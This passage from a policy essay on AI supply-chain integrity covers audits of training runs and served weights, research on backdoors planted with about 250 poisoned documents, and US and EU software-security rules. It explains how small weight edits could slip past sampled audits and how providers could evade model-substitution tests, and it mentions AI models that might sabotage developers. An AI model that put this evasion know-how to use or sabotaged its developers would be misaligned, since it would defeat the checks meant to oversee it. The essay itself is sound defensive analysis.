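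The repeatable software cost about five times as much to run as a well-optimised conventional version, so Gensyn trained its model on about a tenth as much data as a comparable open model. Gensyn's model scored worse on standard tests. The run took roughly 85,000 steps, so volunteers would need to coordinate to be sure they had covered them all.

Auditors also need to trust Gensyn's calculation library, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. If somebody tampered with the official library before training, every auditor who used it could reproduce the same altered result, just as engineers using Thompson's infected compiler would have reproduced his backdoor. A second team could reduce this risk by writing its own version of the library from a published specification.

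### Checking a run without seeing the data

Many AI developers would hesitate to show their training data even to an outside auditor. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let them prove that they performed a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers involved. The main difficulty has been the amount of computation required. Srivastava and colleagues report that one system for training took 22 minutes to process a batch of 16 images, while their own method took six seconds.

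Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that needs less computation. The developer would commit to hashes of the data, starting weights and model design before training, and to hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices installed by the auditor would record traffic between the machines during the run. If the auditor questioned a step, the developer would repeat it and produce a proof that a sample of the calculations matched the commitments. The network recordings should stop a developer from inventing a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.

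They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built the system yet. They list 13 unsolved problems, the riskiest of which is proving the backward pass at a useful scale. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

Even a working version might miss a small edit. It would check 4,605 values chosen at random from a table of results. That sample would be practically certain to reveal tampering if at least 1% of the table's values had been changed. If an insider had changed only one value in a million, the sample would have less than a 0.5% chance of including a changed one. A backdoor that alters only a handful of neurons could be that small.

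### Repeating post-training in full

Full repetition is more realistic for short post-training runs. It would also be especially useful there, because an insider can choose the private examples used in post-training. vLLM's *Reproducibility* documentation already describes settings for repeating reinforcement learning bit for bit, with an example for a model with half a billion parameters. If deterministic software made a two-day run take 35% longer, the original and the repeat would each take about 2.7 days. That seems reasonable for a final fine-tuning run on a model that millions of people will use.

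Some reinforcement learning runs now take far more computing than this, and repeating them in full would be expensive. They can also involve web searches and other tools that return different results when used again, so the developer would have to save every tool's output and replay it during the repeat.

Checking the scores from a training run would take less computing than repeating the run. The developer could save the model's answers and the scores they received, and somebody outside the original team could then run the approved reward script on all the saved answers and compare the scores. If an insider had briefly substituted another script, as SUNSPOT did with Orion's source code, the two sets of scores should differ. Rescoring would still take a lot of computing if the scores came from a large model. The developer could separately repeat a sample of the weight updates, using the saved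 answers as fixed data.

### Signed records of a training job

To repeat a training run, an auditor needs a reliable record of what went into it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that makes this record itself instead of relying on the developer. The platform hashes the dataset, any starting model, the settings and the finished model. It also records details of the software environment, the run's logs and its test results. It then signs the record with its own key, and anyone with the public key can check whether a file has changed.

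The researchers tested AIBoMGen on one computer with a consumer GPU. Making the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The checks detected changes to the recorded files. The training jobs were small ones that sorted data into categories or predicted numbers, so the tests are weak evidence of how AIBoMGen would perform on a job using thousands of GPUs.

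Users of AIBoMGen can upload data and choose settings, but they can't run their own code, because it might falsify the record or avoid making one. SLSA's Build Level 3 keeps signing keys away from the build for the same reason. AIBoMGen offers only a few fixed training workflows that its operators have approved. This would be too restrictive for researchers who change their training code every day, but a developer could use a similar system for the final run of a model it plans to release.

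Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a later version could let each approved organisation sign with its own key. That looks like a step backwards when the suspect is an insider at the developer, because the developer would again be vouching for its own work.

They also describe Atlas, a system that uses a protected area of an Intel processor to record a model's training and later use. It writes each step to a log that nobody can alter and produces signed statements for the model's users. With Atlas, users rely on the processor's protections more than on the honesty of the platform's operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that it requires special hardware and doesn't use a standard format for its records. Their own platform could add similar hardware later, which might allow users to run more of their own code safely.

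### An exact copy of a poisoned model

Repeating a training run exactly has the same limit as rebuilding XZ from its poisoned archive. If an insider gets poisoned documents into the approved dataset, everyone who trains on it will reproduce the backdoor. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that harmful data in a valid format would pass AIBoMGen's checks.

Souly and colleagues (2025) used about 250 documents to plant backdoors in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed stayed about the same as the models grew, so poison can make up a smaller share of a larger dataset. At the earlier estimate of 287,000 tokens, 250 documents would be about 0.00007% of the text used to train OPEN-1B.

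Donaghy and colleagues' audit can establish which documents a model trained on, but somebody still has to find the harmful ones and work out what the model learned from them. Their claim that the audit lets people be certain which biases a model may contain is therefore too strong. The narrower claim, that the audit can detect a backdoor planted with undisclosed data, is sound. Publishing the dataset also lets outsiders search it for poisoned data, including with language models, and replaying a training step can confirm whether the model learned from a suspicious document.

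### Recomputing the answers of a model in service

A developer could pass every training audit and still serve different weights. Hashing the weights as a server loads them helps, but an auditor can also check the model's answers. Checking answers once seemed impractical because the same model often answered the same question differently, even with random word choice switched off. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Changing the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, which affects how the results are rounded.

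Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness disappears if the provider records five things:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights
- how the work was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

With this information, ordinary serving software usually gave identical results on repeated runs, without settings that slow it down. Cankaya traced the exceptions to a few programs that handle quantized weights and add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

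Cankaya also wrote software that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test on a model with 4 billion parameters, none of 71 million intermediate values differed from the GPU's. An auditor therefore doesn't need the same GPUs as the provider, but does need a copy of the weights. The method currently works only for Nvidia chips, and it can check a model's answers but not its training.

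Exact recomputation can expose a substituted model, an unapproved quantization or an undeclared adapter. If the auditor uses the approved system prompt, it should also expose most system prompt changes like the one at xAI. It can't find a backdoor in the approved weights, because the auditor's copy will produce the same harmful answer.

It also depends on the auditor choosing an affected request. If p is the share of false records and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

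1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 gives about a 96% chance of finding a false one. If an insider swaps the model for only one request in a million, the chance of finding a swap falls to 0.3%. The auditor also chooses from the provider's own records, so an insider could leave the altered answers out. Customers could keep copies of their requests and answers for an auditor to compare with the provider's records.

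### Testing for a substituted model from outside

Customers usually receive only text and perhaps the probability the model gave each word. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could detect a provider secretly switching to a cheaper model. Quantized versions were especially hard to recognise.

| Test | Result with quantized versions | How a provider could evade it |
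|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | About 50% accuracy, no better than guessing | No evasion needed |
| Ask the model what it is | The model named its family, but not reliably its size or quantization | Give it a false identity in the system prompt |
| Compare the statistics of many answers | Detected less than 20% of the time for smaller models | Switch models for only some requests |
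| Compare scores on standard tests | Scores usually too close to tell | Send recognised test questions to the genuine model |
| Compare word probabilities with a trusted copy | The strongest of these tests, though software and hardware also cause small differences | Stop providing the probabilities |

Bigger substitutions are easier to spot. Earlier research that Cai and colleagues cite distinguished different companies' models by their style about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time.

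Cai and colleagues also tried the simplest test, comparing a provider's answers with those from a local copy of the model. They switched off random word choice and asked 100 questions, but the answers never matched exactly. They suspected GPU nondeterminism and differences in the providers' software. Cankaya's later results suggest that much of the mismatch comes from missing information. If providers of open models published the five details with each answer, customers could often demand an exact match.

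That wouldn't help customers of a closed model, who have no trusted copy to run. They can compare this month's answers with last month's, but a difference might only mean that the developer released an approved update. An insider could also leave the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Most of these tests failed to detect quantization, which slightly changes most of a model's weights, so they would probably not detect a backdoor meant for one customer.

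## Government software supply-chain rules since SolarWinds and their use for AI models

Governments can demand more proof from a developer than ordinary customers can, because they buy a lot of software and can write laws. After the SolarWinds intrusion, the US government made its software suppliers promise to follow good practice. It later planned to collect evidence and check a sample, but dropped that plan within five months. In January 2026 it stopped requiring the promise as well. Meanwhile, the European Union has been phasing in a law backed by fines.

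### The 2021 order and NIST's framework

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021), in May 2021, five months after FireEye exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. The order states that commercial software often lacks "adequate controls to prevent tampering by malicious actors". It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance for suppliers on matters such as separate build environments and code provenance.

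The guidance had to cover three kinds of assurance from suppliers: an attestation that they followed secure practices, records demonstrating this if a purchaser requested them, and a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), which lists the components in a product. Federal documents call the records "artifacts", but SLSA uses that word for the software itself.

Customers can use a software bill of materials (SBOM) to check whether a product contains a library with a known flaw, but an SBOM would not have exposed SUNBURST. The attackers put the backdoor in Orion's own code, so an accurate SBOM would have listed the same components with or without it.

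NIST responded with the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). The latest draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), contains sensible advice on most of the ways attackers have tampered with software. It advises companies to minimise people's direct access to build services, verify their compilers and store hashes separately from release files. It also recommends checking whether outside libraries have changed owners, which might have drawn attention to event-stream. Other recommendations are to release updates in stages and let customers undo them. The draft lists reproducible builds as one example of good practice.

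These are only examples, because Booth and colleagues describe the outcomes a company should aim for and leave the methods to the company. In one example, a code owner approves all changes made "by others", but Booth and colleagues don't specify who approves the owner's changes. The lone maintainers of colors and node-ipc could have followed that advice and still published their sabotage. NIST closed comments on the draft in January 2026, and it was still a draft in March.

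### A signature from the supplier

NIST's guidance was not binding by itself. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made it binding on federal agencies in September 2022 with memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*. Before using outside software, an agency had to get a signed statement that the producer followed the required practices. This *self-attestation* was the minimum. If the software was important enough, the agency could require an assessment by an outside firm. It could also ask for an SBOM or other records.

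A supplier that couldn't promise to follow every required practice could still sell its software if it listed the ones it didn't follow, explained how it was reducing the risk and provided a plan to fix the gaps. Neither the supplier nor the agency could publish this explanation, so other customers would not have learned about the gaps from it.

OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (M-23-16, June 2023) narrowed agencies' duty to collect statements from software producers. Agencies no longer had to collect them from the producers of components inside a product, because the producer of the finished product was responsible for those components. OMB also exempted free software, including web browsers, because users can't negotiate with the producer. But an agency that accepted a supplier's plan to fix its gaps now had to ask OMB for an extension or stop using the software.

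These choices were practical, since an agency could not realistically have asked Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby, to fill in a federal form. But they also meant that nobody had to vouch directly for some of the code that attackers are most likely to target.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA released its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* on 11 March 2024. In it, suppliers promised to build software in secure environments, make a good-faith effort to keep their source code supply chains trustworthy, maintain provenance records and check for vulnerabilities. CISA's *Self Attestation Common Form* (2024) warned that wilfully providing false information might be a crime.

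CISA made the form easier to sign while drafting it. An earlier version of CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* required the signature of the company's chief executive or chief operating officer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* reports that the final version also let a designee sign. CISA also added the words "to the greatest extent feasible" to the promise to maintain provenance, according to JD Supra's *CISA Opens Repository for Submission of Software Security Attestation Forms*.

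The larger weakness is that the form described a company's general practices rather than a particular file. Chainguard's *CISA Secure Software Development Attestation Form (Draft)* reproduces a draft in which the signatory states that the company "presently makes consistent use of" the listed practices. A manager at SolarWinds might have signed that in good faith in March 2020, while SUNSPOT was replacing source code on the build server. The statement would perhaps have been wrong, and the agency would still have received the backdoor.

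### A plan to check the promises

NIST had already advised agencies facing higher risks to monitor whether suppliers kept their promises and to review more detailed technical records. In January 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden tried to make some checks routine through Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). The order noted that some suppliers committed to good practice but left well-known, exploitable flaws in their software.

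The plan was to work in this order:

1. New contract terms would require suppliers to send CISA a machine-readable attestation, supporting evidence and a list of their civilian agency customers.
2. CISA would check that every attestation was complete.
3. CISA would continuously compare a sample of attestations with the evidence.
4. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results, naming the supplier and software version.
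5. The director could refer failed attestations to the Attorney General.

This was much better than collecting signatures, because a supplier could not know whether CISA would choose its attestation, and a public failure would have hurt sales to private customers too. But the evidence was only to be "high-level". If it consisted of policies and summary reports, SolarWinds could have supplied good ones without anybody noticing that attackers had replaced a source file. CISA would have needed something closer to SLSA provenance, or two builds to compare, to find that kind of attack.

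On 6 June 2025, before anyone could see how well the scheme worked, President Trump deleted all of it by signing Executive Order 14306, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). Biden's timetable had given officials until about the middle of that month to begin changing the contract rules. Trump kept the instruction to update NIST's framework, which led to the December 2025 draft. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the order as moving some responsibilities from the federal government to industry and removing others.

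### What binds suppliers in December 2026

OMB withdrew both of its earlier memoranda on 23 January 2026 and replaced them with M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). The new memorandum makes each agency head responsible for the software on the agency's network. Agencies must keep an inventory of software and hardware and write policies that suit their own risks. They may still use the attestation form or ask for an SBOM, but they don't have to. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) also describes the older materials as optional.

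A supplier has no government-wide duty to attest. Its obligations depend on its contract with each agency. Biden's 2021 order still exists, but it instructs officials and affects suppliers only through the terms those officials put in contracts. If an agency does ask for the attestation form, signing it dishonestly is still risky.

One provision of M-26-05 could be useful for AI. OMB advises agencies that request an SBOM from a cloud company to ask for one covering the "runtime production environment", meaning the software that is running. For a model served over the internet, such a list could include the hash of the weights in use. The memorandum doesn't tell agencies to ask for this hash, but it would be more relevant to tampering than a promise about development practices.

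### Was the paperwork worth it?

OMB said it made the change because the old process was "unproven and burdensome" and rewarded compliance over real security. It also said the rules had ignored insecure hardware.

"Unproven" seems fair. The government had planned to count the products that fell short and the extensions it granted, but there seem to be no published figures showing that suppliers who signed the form suffered fewer compromises. Such figures would be hard to produce because successful attacks of this kind are rare, victims may not discover them for months, and companies that were already careful would probably have found the form easiest to sign. The memorandum, only a few paragraphs long, also offers no evidence that the process failed.

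The complaint about burden is weaker, at least for large companies. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner replies for SAFECode, an industry group, that its members did not find attestation especially burdensome. Their main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. A company with a mature security programme would already meet the framework and produce the records. This argument applies less to a small supplier without such a programme, which might have to hire people to create the records and would gain less from each sale.

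Ending the requirement to use the standard form may also create paperwork. A supplier with 20 agency customers could have to answer 20 questionnaires instead of signing one form. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) expects more uncertainty for suppliers because agencies can now make different demands. SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* finds it odd that OMB dropped the requirement while still endorsing the form and SBOMs.

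Agencies usually can't tell whether a supplier's self-attestation is true, which is the best objection to the practice. Biden's response was to check a sample of attestations, while Trump's was to let each agency decide what it needs. Trump's approach could work for an agency with its own security engineers, but a small agency that buys the same product will probably still rely on the supplier's word.

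### The case against SolarWinds

Before the attack, SolarWinds had a "Security Statement" on its website that described its access controls, password rules and secure development process. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the company and its security chief, Tim Brown, accusing them of misleading investors.

A federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024, leaving only the claims about the company's Security Statement (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*). The SEC alleged that SolarWinds gave employees administrative access largely indiscriminately while telling the public that it strictly limited access, and that a researcher had warned the company about a publicly available server password, "solarwinds123". At that stage the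 judge was deciding whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, not whether they were true.

The SEC permanently dropped the case on 20 November 2025, before it reached that point, according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). The agency said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

In the 2024 ruling, the judge dismissed the claims about SolarWinds' press releases, blog posts and podcasts because those statements were too vague for investors to rely on. The company still faced liability for the page where it had described its security specifically. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an AI company to publish general statements about safety and avoid checkable ones about how it protects its weights. A legal duty to publish specific information would rule out that approach.

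Suing individuals can also discourage them from recording problems. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared security chiefs would stop documenting weaknesses. Downes and colleagues report that the judge had found it ironic that the SEC accused Brown of hiding risks from senior managers while relying on evidence that he had repeatedly raised them. Any rule that depends on internal records should protect the employees who record problems.

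### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to almost anyone who sells software or connected devices in the EU, whether or not the buyer is a government. It generally exempts open-source software that nobody sells commercially and sets lighter rules for organisations that support such projects.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must protect programs and settings from unauthorized modification, keep a machine-readable list of components and distribute updates securely. They must also fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period of normally at least five years. These duties apply in full from 11 December 2027, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

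The reporting requirements took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more details within 72. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents, including those that could put malicious code into a product. If the law had existed in December 2020, the deadlines would have started with FireEye's call to SolarWinds. The law would not have helped in the months before the call, because SolarWinds didn't know there was anything to report.

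In the EU, manufacturers may assess and vouch for most ordinary products themselves, but they must keep technical documentation that the authorities can demand to see. A minority of more sensitive products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment.

The table compares what each rule asks of a supplier:

| Rule | Promise | Evidence | Outside check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
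| 2021 order and NIST framework | Called for | On request | Not required | Guidance |
| OMB's 2022 and 2023 memoranda | Signed form | If the agency asked | If the agency asked | Withdrawn |
| January 2025 order | Machine-readable form | Sent with the form | CISA checks a sample | Scheme deleted before it began |
| OMB's 2026 memorandum | If the agency asks | If the agency asks | The agency decides | In force |
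| Cyber Resilience Act | Declaration of conformity | Technical documentation and component list | Required for some products; authorities can inspect others | Reporting in force, the rest from December 2027 |

The act generally doesn't cover chatbots that people use only through a website, or other purely online services. But if a company sells an app that can't work without a model on the company's servers, the act probably covers the server side as well. Even then, its general duty to prevent unauthorized changes doesn't specify how a manufacturer should prove that it is serving the weights its evaluators tested.

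### NIST's advice for AI models

In July 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, a generative AI supplement to its *Secure Software Development Framework*. The supplement is voluntary, but it directly addresses training data and weights, which ordinary software guidance leaves out.

NIST recommends checking data for poisoning and tampering before training or fine-tuning, and tracking its origin when known. It also recommends limiting access to model weights, monitoring them for changes and storing them separately from the training data. Its suggested protections include hashes, digital signatures and requiring several people to authorize access. It also suggests that developers provide hashes or signatures for finished models.

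A developer that did all this would be much harder to attack. But SP 800-218A covers developing models and integrating them into other software, and leaves deploying and operating them out of scope. NIST's advice therefore doesn't cover the point at which an insider could load different weights onto a server. It also doesn't require the signed model to be the one the evaluators tested.

### The missing duty in AI law

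The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Developers who follow the code's safety and security chapter evaluate their models, often with independent evaluators, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each one. They also protect weights they haven't made public and guard against insiders, including AI models that might sabotage the developer's work.

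The code does not require developers to show that the released model is the one that was evaluated. A developer can describe the model and its test results to the AI Office without providing a hash that links them to the model on the servers. The Commission has the power to evaluate models and request access to them, so it could ask for this link in an investigation, but until it does, it relies on the developer's description.

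California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer in one respect because it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification by people inside or outside the company. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risks.

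SB 53 doesn't require proof that the deployed model is the one that was evaluated. Secretly swapping in a different model might break the law, because the substitute could count as new or substantially modified. But outsiders would have no hash to compare, so they probably wouldn't know about the swap. The employees who published the original test results might be protected, since the law excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

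US federal law has no such requirement, and the old OMB rules would not have imposed one even if they had survived. If a contractor had built a product around another company's model, only the contractor would have needed to sign, because the model would have been a third-party component. An agency that downloaded a free open model would not have needed a signature from anyone.

### What the duty could contain

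A rule modelled on these software laws would first require a declaration for each model release, rather than one for the whole company. The developer would declare that the weights it serves are those its evaluators tested, or that it made them from the tested weights by a listed conversion. The declaration would also cover adapters, standing instructions and safeguards. As under M-22-18, a developer could list exceptions, such as a quantized version that had received only automated tests. Unlike M-22-18, the rule should make at least a summary of those exceptions public.

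The developer would attach evidence in a standard format that software can check. This would include the evaluators' signed hashes, records of every conversion and emergency override, and each server's report of the weights it had loaded. NIST already advises companies to archive each software release with its provenance. Doing the same for AI models would let an investigator examine a model long after the company had replaced it.

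A regulator or approved auditor would then test a sample of the declarations, as CISA would have done under the January 2025 order. It should be able to pick servers to check without notice, compare the hashes of their weights with those of the evaluated weights, and inspect the conversion records. It could publish whether each model passed without revealing the weights or training data. The developer would also have to report any unapproved weights in service within 24 hours of finding them, a duty modelled on the Cyber Resilience Act.

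The rule would need to say which changes require a new declaration. New weights, adapters and conversion methods clearly should. System prompts change much more often, so it might be enough to record each version immediately and declare them together every month, with an earlier declaration for changes to safety instructions.

The direct costs look modest next to those of training a frontier model, since developers can compute hashes automatically. Giving auditors access would cost more, even if they worked inside the developer's data centre so that the weights never left it. A small developer that fine-tunes an open model for 50 customers should not face the same process, so it seems sensible that SB 53 places the heaviest duties on large developers.

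### When the signatory is the suspect

The declaration's first weakness is that the person signing it may be the insider. An executive who has secretly ordered a model swap will also sign a statement that none took place. The threat of prosecution may deter some people, but prosecutors would have to discover the lie and prove it was deliberate.

Allowing a designee to sign creates a second problem. The executive could ask an honest compliance manager to sign on the basis of false records. This would protect the executive, because the person who signed the false statement would not have known it was false. The rule could require a senior executive to sign as well, and require each signatory to state what they had personally checked.

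Evidence is more robust than a signed statement, unless the signatory can give orders to everyone who produces it. To prevent this, an outside organisation could hold the evaluators' key, and the servers could send their reports directly to the auditor. CISA's planned checks would have been weak on this point because suppliers would have chosen and submitted the evidence themselves.

The auditor's visit is the part most likely to work if the signatory is dishonest, as long as the auditor chooses the servers and can measure them with its own tools. The developer also must not be able to dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome result. Employees need a safe way to tell the auditor where to look, because an executive could keep the swapped model on a few servers that aren't listed in any inventory. SB 53 already protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, and a tip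 from one of them might well be more useful than many additional signed forms.
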